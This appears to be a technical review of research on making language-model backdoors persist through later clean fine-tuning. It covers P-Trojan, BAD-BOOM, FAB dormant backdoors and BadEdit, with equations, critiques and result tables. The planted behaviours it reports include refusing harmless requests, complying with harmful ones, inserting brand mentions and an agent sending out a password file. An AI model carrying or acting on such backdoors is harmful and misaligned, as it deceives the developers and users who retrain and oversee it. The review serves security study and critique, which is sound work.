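Cui and colleagues assume an attacker who has data for one task, the target task, and doesn't know what else the user will train on. The first stage is a search for a sequence of tokens $\tau$, appended to the prompts of that task, that solves

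$$\tau^* = \arg\max_\tau \frac{G_b^{\top}G_c}{\|G_b\|\,\|G_c\|}, \qquad G_b = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_b}{\partial E_L(x+\tau)}\right], \quad G_c = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_c}{\partial E_L(x)}\right].$$

Here $E_L(x)$ denotes the vectors that the model's last layer produces for the prompt $x$. Gradients written with capital letters are with respect to these vectors, while $g_b$ and $g_c$ are with respect to the weights.

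The second stage is ordinary SFT on a mixture of clean and triggered examples, which minimises $\mathcal{L}_c + \mathcal{L}_b$. Unlike RIPPLe's loss, this loss has no penalty for conflicting gradients, so the attacker relies on the trigger alone to align the gradients.

Gradients at the last layer have far fewer entries than gradients over billions of weights, so comparing them takes less compute. Cui and colleagues also argue that distances between very long vectors carry little information. That is a weak reason to leave the weights out, because the first-order formula needs the inner product over all of them. Zhan and colleagues computed a version of this inner product for models of up to 30 billion parameters.

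### Three small models and two rounds of clean tuning

Cui and colleagues tested three base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The target task was labelling film reviews from SST-2. The poisoned model was meant to respond with one fixed refusal sentence instead of a label when the trigger was present.

Clean tuning had two rounds of three passes each. The first used 5,000 clean SST-2 examples, which teach correct answers on the task the attacker poisoned. The second used 5,000 school maths problems from GSM8K and 467 short programming exercises from MBPP. For at least the two larger models, the second round also included 2,000 clean SST-2 examples.

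The experiments compared P-Trojan with three other attacks. BadNet used an unoptimised trigger, a fixed string of rare tokens. BadNet-CE used a loss-optimised trigger, made of tokens chosen to make the refusal as likely as possible. Both triggers were the same length as P-Trojan's, and the attacker trained all three into the model with the same number of steps and the same share of poisoned data. BadEdit writes the backdoor directly into the weights. Each cell below gives the ASR at release, after the first round and after the second.

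| Attack | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised trigger | 100 → 70 → 10% | 87 → 4 → 2% | 46 → 0 → 0% |
| Loss-optimised trigger | 100 → 91 → 15% | 100 → 77 → 29% | 100 → 4 → 17% |
| BadEdit | 69 → 48 → 51% | 49 → 53 → 55% | 53 → 54 → 52% |
| P-Trojan | 100 → 100 → 99% | 100 → 100 → 100% | 100 → 100 → 100% |

The comparison with the loss-optimised trigger is the most informative. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the unoptimised trigger never worked well, so its collapse might only reflect a weak start. The loss-optimised trigger started at 100%, as P-Trojan's did, but dropped to 4% after the first round. Optimising the tokens was therefore not enough to make the backdoor last, and the attacker's choice of objective made a large difference.

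BadEdit kept nearly all of its effect in the two larger models, so its persistence, measured as a ratio, is close to P-Trojan's. Its final ASR is about half as high because its ASR in those models was never much above 50%.

Cui and colleagues measured the ASR in every column on SST-2 sentences containing the trigger. After the second round, a P-Trojan model still refused to label film reviews that contained the trigger. They did not test whether the trigger also causes refusals on maths problems. They report one figure per setting, without error bars.

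They also conclude that trigger optimisation is more necessary for larger models, since the unoptimised trigger's attack success rate at release fell from 100% to 87% to 46% as size increased. But the triggers had 3, 15 and 10 tokens respectively, and one of the three models belongs to a different family, so size is only one of several possible causes.

Several variations on Qwen2.5-1.5B left the result almost unchanged. The ASR stayed at 100% through both rounds with GSM8K as the target task, where the normal answer is a worked solution. The ASR was also 100% after further training on SST-5, which grades sentiment on five levels. When maths and code came before the clean SST-2 data, the ASR was 99% after the first round and 98% after the second. The planted output in the main tests was short and fixed, and none of these variations used one that had to adapt to the prompt.

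The claim that P-Trojan preserves normal accuracy is less well supported. After both rounds, the poisoned Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 41% of GSM8K problems, compared with 58.9% for an unpoisoned model and 54% to 55% for the other attacks. With the order of the rounds reversed, it solved about 58%, so the backdoor doesn't always cause this loss. Cui and colleagues don't explain the gap. They also don't report a false triggering rate, so some of the wrong answers could be refusals of clean problems.

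A user who screens incoming prompts might catch the trigger. BadActs, a detector that examines a model's internal activations, identified 99% of the triggered inputs but also flagged 10% of the clean ones. If one prompt in 1,000 contained the trigger, about 99% of the flagged prompts would be clean.

### Replay and partial freezing

The 2,000 SST-2 examples in the second round are data replay, in which a developer mixes old training data into new so that the model keeps its earlier skills. Cui and colleagues repeated the second round on Qwen2.5-1.5B without these examples. They also tried FREEZE, which keeps some of the model's weights fixed, also without replay.

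| Second round | ASR | SST-2 accuracy | GSM8K accuracy | MBPP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no replay | 67% | 80.8% | 46.0% | 45.8% |
| All weights, with replay | 100% | 87.8% | 41.0% | 46.2% |
| FREEZE | 100% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 9.8% |

Training on maths and code without replay removed a third of the backdoor's effect. The first-order formula may explain this loss. P-Trojan aligns the backdoor's gradient with the gradient of clean SST-2 training, and replay keeps some SST-2 steps in the second round. The objective does not align the backdoor's gradient with those of maths or code training, which may be at any angle to it.

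Replay was not enough to preserve the other triggers on this model. The unoptimised one stayed at 0%, and the loss-optimised one rose only from 4% to 17%. This supports the idea that replay helps a backdoor when its gradient matches that of the user's training.

The FREEZE result is simpler to explain, because the user's training doesn't change anything the attacker stored in the frozen weights. Freezing also limits what the model can learn. Its MBPP accuracy was 9.8%, compared with 45.8% when all weights were trained, and a developer who wanted a coding model would not accept such a low score.

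Cui and colleagues conclude that efforts to preserve a model's skills also preserve the backdoor. A developer might preserve it without intending any replay, because large instruction-tuning collections cover many tasks and may well include the attacker's. But such a collection also contains far more unrelated data than the 5,467 maths and code examples in this test, and those examples alone reduced the ASR to 67%.

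### A positive cosine that gave no protection

To show that alignment causes persistence, Cui and colleagues compared the cosines of two triggers. The unoptimised trigger had a cosine of 0.20, and its attack success rate fell from 100% to 70% after clean SST-2 training. They describe this trigger as misaligned, with updates that conflict with the backdoor. P-Trojan's trigger had a cosine of 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100%. These success rates match the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

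But a cosine of 0.20 is positive, so by the first-order formula the step lowers the backdoor loss, as in the second row of the worked example. The unoptimised backdoor should therefore have become slightly stronger. Instead it lost 30 points, which the sign of the first-order term cannot explain.

One possible reason is that the cosine was computed from the wrong gradients. Zhan and colleagues measured the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient in weight space. For ordinary backdoors it was negative in all three of their models (3, 7 and 30 billion parameters), and clean SFT cut the ASR from 100% to between 7% and 20%. The unoptimised trigger in P-Trojan's test may also have had a negative inner product over the weights, despite a positive one at the last layer. Nobody has published both numbers for the same backdoor.

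A positive cosine at the last layer is also easy to get. Because the objective uses only the prompt's vectors, it concerns just the first token of the answer. Suppose the model currently favours some token $k$, the correct label begins with $a$, and the refusal begins with $b$. The two gradients are then roughly

$$G_c \approx u_k - u_a, \qquad G_b \approx u_k - u_b,$$

where $u_k$, $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the output-layer rows for those tokens. If the rows are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine is 0.5. The clean task and the backdoor have nothing in common in this example except that both require the model to stop saying $k$. Once it has learned to do so, the shared part of the gradients disappears.

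The timing makes this more than a curiosity. The attacker chooses the trigger on the model as it was before poisoning, and the user's training starts from the poisoned one. (In their pseudocode, Cui and colleagues take gradients with respect to the weights instead, so it is unclear which version produced the 0.20 and 0.60.)

Alternatively, the first-order term may have been too small to matter. Zhan and colleagues' ordinary backdoors had losses between about 0.00002 and 0.00007 at release. A loss that close to its minimum usually has a tiny gradient, which makes the first-order change tiny at any angle. How much the backdoor weakens in later steps would then depend on the curvature term in the expansion, which describes how steeply the backdoor's loss rises as the weights move away. *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* by Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) addresses this curvature.

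The strength of the backdoor at release may also explain part of P-Trojan's advantage. Among backdoors with almost no first-order interaction with clean training, Zhan and colleagues found that the weakest kept an ASR of 23% after SFT and the strongest kept up to 95%. Two backdoors with an ASR of 100% can have very different losses, because ASR stops rising once every test prompt succeeds. Cui and colleagues report ASR but not the loss at release, so P-Trojan's trigger may have produced a stronger backdoor as well as a better-aligned one.

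### Assumptions behind the loss bound

Cui and colleagues support P-Trojan with a bound on the backdoor loss after the user's training. If that training changes the weights by $\delta$, whose length is at most $\Delta$, and the clean loss on the target task does not rise, they derive

$$\mathcal{L}_b(\theta+\delta) \le \mathcal{L}_b(\theta) + \frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2 - \upsilon G\Delta\cos\varphi_E.$$

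Here $\beta$ limits the curvature, $G$ is the maximum length of the last-layer gradients, $\upsilon$ is a positive constant that converts them into weight gradients, and $\varphi_E$ is the angle between $G_b$ and $G_c$. They infer that the backdoor loss cannot rise when alignment is perfect.

The formula gives that result only for small changes. If $\beta$ and $\upsilon G$ are both 1 and the cosine is 0.6, the bound stays below the initial loss until $\Delta$ reaches 1.2, but at $\Delta = 2$ it is $2 - 1.2 = 0.8$ above the initial loss. Even with a cosine of 1, the quadratic term is larger than the linear term once $\Delta$ exceeds 2.

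The last term is also too generous. An upper bound on the loss must use the smallest contribution alignment can make, which depends on the minimum length of the gradients. Cui and colleagues use the maximum length, $G$, instead. For a well-planted backdoor, the real gradient is close to zero, so alignment provides almost no protection.

A further gap lies between the last layer and the weights. If $J_b$ and $J_c$ describe how the last layer's vectors respond to the weights for triggered and clean prompts, then

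$$g_b^{\top}g_c = G_b^{\top} J_b J_c^{\top} G_c.$$

In the proof, Cui and colleagues use the same $J$ for both kinds of prompt, although the trigger changes what the model computes. They then treat $JJ^{\top}$ as a single number. For example, $G_b = (2, 1)$ and $G_c = (2, -1)$ have a cosine of 0.6, but if $JJ^{\top}$ scales the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 9, the inner product of the weight gradients is $4 - 9 = -5$. Clean training would then weaken the backdoor, even though the positive cosine at the last layer suggests that it reinforces it.

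Like RIPPLe's derivation, the proof also has the weakness of treating the user's entire training as one step along the clean gradient at the released weights. Developers also usually train with the Adam optimiser, which rescales the gradient for each weight separately, so its first step moves every weight by about the same amount. For example, if $g_b = (1, -2)$ and $g_c = (3, 1)$, the inner product is $+1$ and a plain gradient step strengthens the backdoor. Adam replaces $g_c$ with roughly $(1, 1)$, whose inner product with $g_b$ is $-1$, so the step weakens the backdoor.

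Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, measured how quickly such approximations fail, using ordinary facts, LoRA and models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A first-order approximation predicted the effects of small weight changes with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but five preregistered predictions based on it, about which facts a fine-tuning run would erase, failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any on which they had checked the approximation.

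The effect of a nudge stayed proportional to its size for the whole run, usually 40 steps, with plain gradient descent, but for only about ten steps with Adam. Su and Zhang could still give reliable guarantees for some facts that started far from being forgotten, relative to how much their sensitivity to the weights changed during training. This required tracking that sensitivity through a trial run, which is much more work than computing a single cosine before poisoning, as P-Trojan does.

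This doesn't invalidate the persistence P-Trojan measured, but it means the bound can't show that the backdoor would persist outside the settings tested, all of which involved models of 1.5 billion parameters or fewer and a few thousand clean examples.

Zhan and colleagues have since tried the method on a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter software agent backdoored to run a command that sends out a file of passwords. After clean SFT, the aligned trigger had an ASR of 52%, compared with 40% for an ordinary one. Each trigger was tested on 100 prompts, so the gap could be due to chance. The attacker also had access to some of the developer's training examples, which may have helped both backdoors. Combined with PersistBD, which trains the poisoned model further before release, the aligned trigger reached 100%, compared with 80% for the ordinary trigger with PersistBD.

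## Training the backdoor to tolerate changes in the weights

P-Trojan tries to make the user's updates help the attacker. Other methods assume that clean training will move the weights away from the values the attacker set, so they train the backdoor to keep working over a larger region around those values.

### Narrow and wide minima

Let $\delta$ be the total change that clean training makes to the weights. The backdoor loss afterwards is approximately

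$$\mathcal{L}_b(\theta+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}_b(\theta) + g_b^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H_b\,\delta.$$

Poisoning usually ends near a minimum of the backdoor loss, where $g_b$ is close to zero, so the curvature term matters most. For a single weight, if the loss at release is zero and its curvature is $h$, a drift of $d$ raises the loss to $\tfrac{1}{2}hd^2$.

| Curvature | Loss after a drift of 0.1 | Probability of the attacker's answer | Drift that halves this probability from its initial 100% |
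|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 | 14% | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 98% | 0.59 |

Before clean training, both backdoors succeed every time, and a test of the released model's answers could not tell them apart.

In *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, Zhao and colleagues argue that ordinary backdoors disappear because they tolerate only small changes in the weights. They changed the weights of poisoned models by controlled amounts along two perpendicular directions and measured the backdoor loss at each point. The region of low loss, or basin, was narrow and steep-sided, so even the modest weight changes from clean SFT could move the model out of it.

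Two directions are a small sample in a model with a billion weights. Over all perpendicular directions, the curvature term is the sum $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i\delta_i^2$, where $h_i$ is the curvature along direction $i$ and $\delta_i$ is the distance the weights move along it. The backdoor therefore survives a long move along a flat direction but can be destroyed by a short one along a steep direction. *TSRL* (2026), which proposes a way to train agents without losing their earlier skills, uses the same quadratic approximation and concludes that training should avoid the steep directions. Attackers cannot control the later updates, so they must flatten those directions before release.

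### Worst-case training with BAD-BOOM

The standard tool for this is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which replaces the loss at the current weights with the worst loss nearby:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\; \mathcal{L}_b(\theta+\epsilon).$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, the two backdoors in the table have worst-case losses of 2 and 0.02, so SAM favours the wide basin even though the ordinary loss is zero in both. In practice, each training step begins with a trial move of length $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The optimiser computes the gradient at that point and uses it to update the original weights. Defenders also use SAM. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) applies it to fine-tuning that removes backdoors.

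Zhao and colleagues object that SAM treats all parameters alike, whereas a backdoor typically depends on a small, highly sensitive set of them. In a model with a billion parameters, the trial move may then change the ones that matter too little. Their method, BAD-BOOM, measures each parameter's sensitivity by its Fisher information, the average squared derivative of the output's log-probability with respect to that parameter. It then replaces SAM's sphere with an ellipsoid that is longer in the sensitive directions. One can write such a region, and the trial move it produces, as

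$$\sum_i \frac{\epsilon_i^2}{c_i} \le \rho^2, \qquad \epsilon_i = \rho\,\frac{c_i\, g_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j c_j\, g_j^2}},$$

where $g_i$ is the backdoor gradient for parameter $i$ and $c_i$ grows with its sensitivity. Setting every $c_i$ to 1 gives SAM.

Suppose one sensitive parameter has a gradient of 1 and 10,000 others have gradients of 0.1. SAM's trial move changes the sensitive parameter by only $0.10\rho$, because the others take up most of the permitted length. If $c_i$ equals the squared gradient, the change is $0.71\rho$, about seven times as large. Training must then find weights at which the backdoor tolerates this larger change.

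Zhao and colleagues tested BAD-BOOM on Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B. They planted the backdoors through SFT on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 general instructions. The trigger was a fixed phrase, a keyword or a phrase naming a topic of conversation, and the target behaviour was a fixed insult or a refusal. They then ran clean SFT on film-review sentiment (SST-2), school maths (GSM8K) or general instructions (GPTeacher-Instruct). They report that BAD-BOOM consistently kept a high ASR while the models remained competitive on ordinary tasks.

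Zhao and colleagues compared BAD-BOOM with AdamW, a common version of the Adam optimiser, and with SAM. The AdamW comparison shows how the backdoor fares without any flattening, and the SAM comparison shows what the ellipsoid adds. They did not compare BAD-BOOM with P-Trojan, which takes a different approach, so it is unclear which is better. They conclude that their backdoors are more robust to post-training, but they tested this only on three later SFT tasks, not on preference training or reinforcement learning.

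### Simulating the user's fine-tuning

An attacker can also simulate the user's training during poisoning. RIPPLe considered only a single step, while *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50. Unlike RIPPLe, its method, FAB, produces a model that behaves normally at release and starts to misbehave once the user fine-tunes it. Fine-tuning takes the place of the trigger, so in the main experiments the misbehaviour appears on ordinary prompts. In an extension, it also requires a keyword in the prompt, which makes it a dormant backdoor in the usual sense.

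The objective has three parts:

$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}(\theta, \theta_r) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}\big(\mathrm{FT}_{50}(\theta)\big) + \lambda_3\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta+\varepsilon).$$

The first term keeps the released model's output probabilities close to those of a clean reference model $\theta_r$. The second copies the current weights, trains the copy for 50 steps on Alpaca and penalises the copy if it does not show the target behaviour. The third applies the same penalty after adding random noise $\varepsilon$ to the weights. The factors $\lambda$ weight the three terms.

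An exact gradient for the second part would have to account for how changing the starting weights alters all 50 simulated steps. By the chain rule, this gradient is $J^{\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$, where the matrix $J$ describes that effect and $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is computed on the trained copy. Gloaguen and colleagues replace $J$ with the identity matrix, so they apply the copy's gradient directly to the original weights. They don't have to differentiate through the simulation, but they still have to run it, and the computation required limited their tests to models of 3 billion parameters or fewer.

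They planted three behaviours: mentioning a fast-food brand, complying with harmful requests, and refusing harmless ones. All the released models had already been instruction-tuned, so these were not strictly attacks on base models. The table gives the percentage of answers with the target behaviour before and after 2,000 steps of the user's fine-tuning, with the clean reference model's figure in brackets.

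| Behaviour and model | Before | Alpaca | CodeAlpaca | OpenMathInstruct | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.3 (0.0) | 0.1 (0.1) | 11.3 (0.0) | 27.5 (0.0) | 48.3 (0.0) |
| Brand, Phi-2 | 0.3 (0.0) | 0.6 (0.0) | 47.2 (0.0) | 65.3 (0.0) | 43.8 (0.0) |
| Harmful compliance, Llama-3.2-1B | 14.2 (13.9) | 51.5 (10.6) | 82.8 (32.6) | 93.0 (19.8) | 73.6 (8.8) |
| Harmful compliance, Llama-3.2-3B | 3.1 (4.4) | 55.5 (11.0) | 89.9 (42.7) | 94.7 (24.2) | 92.1 (22.5) |
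| Refusal, Llama-3.2-1B | 1.8 (2.8) | 2.0 (4.0) | 0.7 (0.4) | 25.2 (3.1) | not tested |
| Refusal, Phi-2 | 4.6 (2.6) | 6.0 (5.6) | 8.7 (0.5) | 21.7 (6.3) | not tested |

Harmful compliance was the easiest behaviour to activate. Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens a model's safeguards, as the bracketed figures show, so the attacker only had to amplify an existing tendency. Brand mentions and refusals did not appear after training on Alpaca, which teaches the model to give ordinary, helpful answers to general questions. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also identifies such conflicts between the user's task and the planted behaviour as a limit of the method.

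The released models also performed somewhat worse than the clean ones. Llama-3.2-3B with dormant harmful compliance solved 56.4% of GSM8K problems, compared with 68.5% for the original, and scored 42.7% on a programming test, compared with 56.7%. Someone who compared these scores with the original model's might notice the drop.

Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the user's settings and measured the brand behaviour in Llama-3.2-1B. Each figure below is the percentage of answers that mention the brand, averaged over five runs.

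| User's training | PubMedQA | CodeAlpaca | OpenMathInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: AdamW, learning rate 0.00005, 2,000 steps | 43.6 | 12.7 | 26.1 |
| 10,000 steps | 31.1 | 10.9 | 8.2 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Learning rate 0.00001 | 4.8 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| Learning rate with a gradual (linear) start | 18.8 | 1.0 | 13.7 |
| Adafactor optimiser | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
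| LoRA | 8.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 |

They describe the attack as strongly robust to these choices. The table supports this for longer training on two of the three datasets, but not for the learning rate. Either doubling the rate or dividing it by five nearly eliminated the behaviour. The failure with SGD is harder to interpret, because SGD at a rate suited to AdamW may barely change the weights, leaving the behaviour dormant.

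Although the simulation contained only SFT, the behaviour also appeared after DPO on a standard preference dataset, in 12.0% of answers on average (with a standard deviation of 6.2 points between runs). Without the noise term, it appeared in 0.8% of answers.

Simulated training has produced much stronger results in image classifiers. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues planted backdoors that work only after the user has fine-tuned the model, and only when the trigger is present. They simulated the fine-tuning on ImageNet and differentiated through the simulated steps instead of using the identity approximation. With a vision transformer and LoRA, the ASR was below 1% before the user's training and above 99% after it on each of five other datasets. On one of these datasets, the ASR of an ordinary backdoor fell from 91% to 4%. But an image classifier only has to output one label,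 and the attack also optimised the trigger, so we can't infer from these results that the method would work as well for written answers.

### What each method assumes about the user's updates

With $J$ set to the identity, FAB's simulated steps have the same form as SAM's update. In both, the attacker moves the weights to another point, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. The methods differ in how they choose that point.

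| Method | Where the attacker measures the loss | Assumed size of the user's change | Assumed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | Worst point in a sphere | At most $\rho$ | Any |
| BAD-BOOM | Worst point in an ellipsoid | Larger for sensitive parameters | Any, within the ellipsoid |
| FAB, simulated steps | After 50 steps on Alpaca | What 50 small steps produce | Typical of general instruction tuning |
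| FAB, noise | A random nearby point | Set by the noise, equal in every layer | Random |

SAM and BAD-BOOM need no information about the user's data, but they offer little assurance once the user moves the weights outside the region the attacker chose, as instruction tuning with hundreds of thousands of examples could. The ellipsoid also depends on which directions are sensitive at the released weights, and these can change during training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), which studies safety behaviour rather than backdoors, allows for such changes and finds that they require only modest corrections to its results. Its analysis assumes that the Fisher information changes smoothly and that the weights stay within a limited distance of their starting point.

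FAB's simulation is much shorter than the user's training. It has 50 steps of one example each, while the user trains for 2,000 steps of 32 examples each, or 64,000 examples in all. The simulation did not have to match that length, but a few steps were not enough. On PubMedQA, the brand appeared in 0.5% of answers with one simulated step, 35.3% with 25 and 40.1% with 50. Doubling the number to 100 helped on the code and maths datasets but not on PubMedQA. This is evidence against methods such as RIPPLe that consider only one step, but it is not conclusive. FAB also has to hide the behaviour at the start, which is hard when the harmless model is only one small step from a harmful one.

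When Gloaguen and colleagues replaced Alpaca with PubMedQA, CodeAlpaca or OpenMathInstruct in the simulation, the attack did worst on users who trained on that same dataset. When the simulation and the user both used PubMedQA, the brand appeared in 2.1% of answers, compared with 40.1% when the simulation used Alpaca. At least in this model, guessing the user's dataset correctly would have weakened the attack, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the simulation worked by predicting the user's gradient.

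Random directions were not a substitute either. With the noise term alone, the brand appeared in 0.2% of answers on all three datasets. One possible reason is that random noise moves the weights very little along the few directions on which a behaviour depends. For example, if a model's loss has a curvature of 400 in one of a million directions and is flat in the rest, a random change of length 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.000002 on average, while the worst change of that length raises it by 2. Clean training lies between these extremes, since its steps follow the structure of the data but are not chosen to harm the backdoor.

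*Flatness aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) had earlier combined simulated fine-tuning with a search for a flat region of the loss landscape in image classifiers. Its method first trains a backdoor, then simulates a defender's clean fine-tuning while keeping the backdoor loss low.

### Separating flatness from strength

A backdoor in a wide basin may simply be one that the attacker trained more thoroughly. Treat the attacker's answer as a single yes-or-no choice with log-odds $z$ and probability $p$. The loss and its curvature with respect to $z$ are

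$$\mathcal{L}_b = \log(1+e^{-z}), \qquad \frac{d^2\mathcal{L}_b}{dz^2} = p(1-p).$$

Both are close to $1-p$ when $p$ is near 1, so extra training on the poisoned examples reduces them together. Strengthening the backdoor this way therefore makes the loss somewhat flatter by itself.

By the same formulas, the second-order account can greatly underestimate the backdoor's loss after clean training. Suppose a backdoor has a loss of 0.00005 at release, which corresponds to $z = 9.9$. If clean training reduces $z$ to zero, the attacker's answer has a probability of one half and the true loss is 0.69, but the expansion around the released weights predicts only 0.003. The curvature at the released weights is therefore a poor guide to when a backdoor this strong will fail. The backdoor's survival depends on how far the weights can move before $z$ reaches zero, so the losses that Zhao and colleagues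 measured at a distance are more informative than the local curvature.

The ASR at release does not predict whether a backdoor will survive later training either. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026), the backdoored answer opens with the same refusal as a safe answer and departs from it later. A term called the branching loss helps train this behavior. In Llama-3.1-8B, a backdoor trained without this term had an ASR of 96.2% at release and 0% after further safety training. This result is not evidence that flatness helps a backdoor survive, because the branching loss is meant to reduce the conflict between the backdoor and safety training.

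Zhan and colleagues found that stronger backdoors survive better. Their experiment separated strength from gradient alignment but not from flatness, because the stronger backdoors may also have had wider basins. BAD-BOOM's comparison with AdamW and SAM separates flatness from strength only if all three optimisers reached the same backdoor loss before release.

FAB's noise term provides the best evidence that a backdoor's tolerance to weight changes matters separately from its initial strength. Adding the term raised the rate of brand mentions from 10.8% to 43.6% on PubMedQA, and about 2.5-fold on average across the user settings. A stronger initial behaviour is unlikely to explain the increase, because the objective suppresses the target behaviour at release with or without the term. However, the comparison used a single model with 1 billion parameters, and the planted behaviour was dormant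 at release, unlike that of an ordinary backdoor.

A more direct test would be to poison two copies of one base model with the same data, one using AdamW and the other using SAM, until their backdoor losses match. Putting both copies through identical clean SFT would then show whether the flatter backdoor lasts longer.

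## Editing weights directly, and the cost of each way of planting a backdoor

P-Trojan, BAD-BOOM and FAB all plant a backdoor by training the model on the attacker's examples. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates the change to the weights directly. The technique comes from knowledge editing, which corrects single facts in a model without retraining it.

### Keys and values in a feed-forward layer

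Each layer of a language model such as GPT-2 has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. GPT-2's feed-forward part has two weight matrices. The first produces an intermediate vector $k$, and the second, $W$, turns it into the output $v = Wk$. Knowledge editors treat $k$ as a key and $v$ as the value stored under it. In an example from Li and colleagues, the words "CEO of Apple" produce a key, and the value that $W$ returns leads the model to continue with "Tim Cook". To change the fact, an editor changes $W$ so that the same key returns a different value.

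A trigger has no single key. Attention mixes the surrounding text into the trigger's vector, so its key differs from prompt to prompt. Li and colleagues therefore take one key from each of several poisoned examples and put them side by side as the columns of a matrix $K_b$. For each key they search for the value that makes the attacker's answer most likely, and these values form $V_b$. With $K$ and $V$ for the keys and values of ordinary text, the attacker wants the change $\Delta$ that minimises

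$$\|(W+\Delta)K - V\|^2 + \|(W+\Delta)K_b - V_b\|^2.$$

The first term is small if ordinary text still retrieves its old values, and the second is small if the trigger retrieves the attacker's. Before the edit $WK = V$, so the first term reduces to $\|\Delta K\|^2$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta = R_b K_b^{\top}\big(C + K_b K_b^{\top}\big)^{-1}, \qquad R_b = V_b - WK_b, \qquad C = KK^{\top}.$$

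$R_b$ is the difference between the outputs the attacker wants and the current outputs. It has one column per poisoned example, so 15 examples produce a change to the weight matrix of rank at most 15. In the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, that weight matrix has about 67 million entries. BadEdit adds a second change of the same form, calculated from clean copies of the examples with their correct answers, and spreads the edit over three neighbouring layers.

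The formula also shows why a rare trigger suits this method. With a single trigger key $k$ and gap $r$, the edit changes the output for the trigger and for an ordinary key $q$ by

$$\Delta k = \frac{s}{1+s}\,r, \qquad \Delta q = \frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}q}{1+s}\,r, \qquad s = k^{\top}C^{-1}k.$$

For example, suppose keys have two coordinates, ordinary text mostly uses the first, and $C$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. A trigger with the key $(1, 10)$ gets 99% of the intended change, while an ordinary key $(10, 0)$ gets 0.1% of it. If the trigger's key is instead $(10, 1)$, which is close to ordinary text, the trigger gets 67% and the ordinary key gets 33%. In GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, two common English words reached an ASR of 86% to 92% as triggers, while rarer words and phrases reached 94% to 100%. Li and colleagues suggest that a word with many established uses is hard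 to tie to one malicious output.

### Why about 15 examples suffice

Ordinary training builds the link between trigger and answer through many small updates. With the same 15 examples, it gave GPT2-XL an ASR of 74%, and it needed 1,500 examples to reach 97%. BadEdit computes the link directly, so its examples only need to show how the trigger's key varies with context. Because the layer is linear, an edit that works for the keys in those examples also works for suitable blends of them. If a new prompt gives the trigger a key close to such a blend, the layer returns a similar blend of the attacker's values, all of which lead to the same answer.

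Ten examples were enough for film reviews, while a task about facts needed about 15. Splitting the examples into five small batches worked better than applying them all in one edit, and Li and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between the examples. The example counts exclude the text used to compute $C$, which Li and colleagues took from statistics that earlier researchers had collected on 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. An attacker with a new model would have to compute these statistics, but could use any ordinary public text.

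### BadEdit after clean training

GPT2-XL and GPT-J are base models in the strict sense. In part of their test, Li and colleagues instruction-tuned them with three passes over Alpaca, updating all the weights. For the two classification tasks, they instead fine-tuned the models on the complete clean training set. Each cell below gives the ASR at release and after the clean training.

| Task and clean training | Model | BadEdit | Ordinary poisoning, same 15 examples |
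|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, fine-tuning on the task | GPT2-XL | 100 → 100% | 74 → 22% |
| | GPT-J | 100 → 89% | 95 → 0% |
| News topics, fine-tuning on the task | GPT2-XL | 100 → 100% | 31 → 3% |
| | GPT-J | 100 → 85% | 0 → 0% |
| A person's mother tongue, Alpaca | GPT2-XL | 100 → 100% | 67 → 0% |
| | GPT-J | 100 → 100% | 42 → 0% |
| Opinion on a topic, Alpaca | GPT2-XL | 96 → 83% | 98 → 14% |
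| | GPT-J | 97 → 84% | 95 → 11% |

These figures are high, given that the only protection against clean training that Li and colleagues describe is the choice of a rare trigger. But the table doesn't show that an edited backdoor outlasts a well-trained one, because the ordinary poisoning in the comparison used only 15 examples, which is far too few. Li and colleagues also trained backdoors on 67,349 examples, which brought the ASR at release to 99% or more, but they don't report the ASR of those backdoors after clean training.

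The attacker's answer is a single word in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, the opinion task, it is a short negative reply that names the topic, and instruction tuning clearly weakened only this behaviour. The edit also seems to tie the trigger to particular words more than to their meaning. When Li and colleagues changed the label for a negative review from "Negative" to "Bad", the ASR at release fell from 100% to about 60% in both models. Rewording the prompt lowered it by only 7 or 8 points.

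The key-value account offers a reason why an edit might survive. A step of plain gradient descent on clean text with keys $q_i$ changes $W$ by $-\eta\sum_i g_i q_i^{\top}$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at the layer's output. For the trigger's key, the output then changes by

$$-\eta\sum_i g_i\,(q_i^{\top}k),$$

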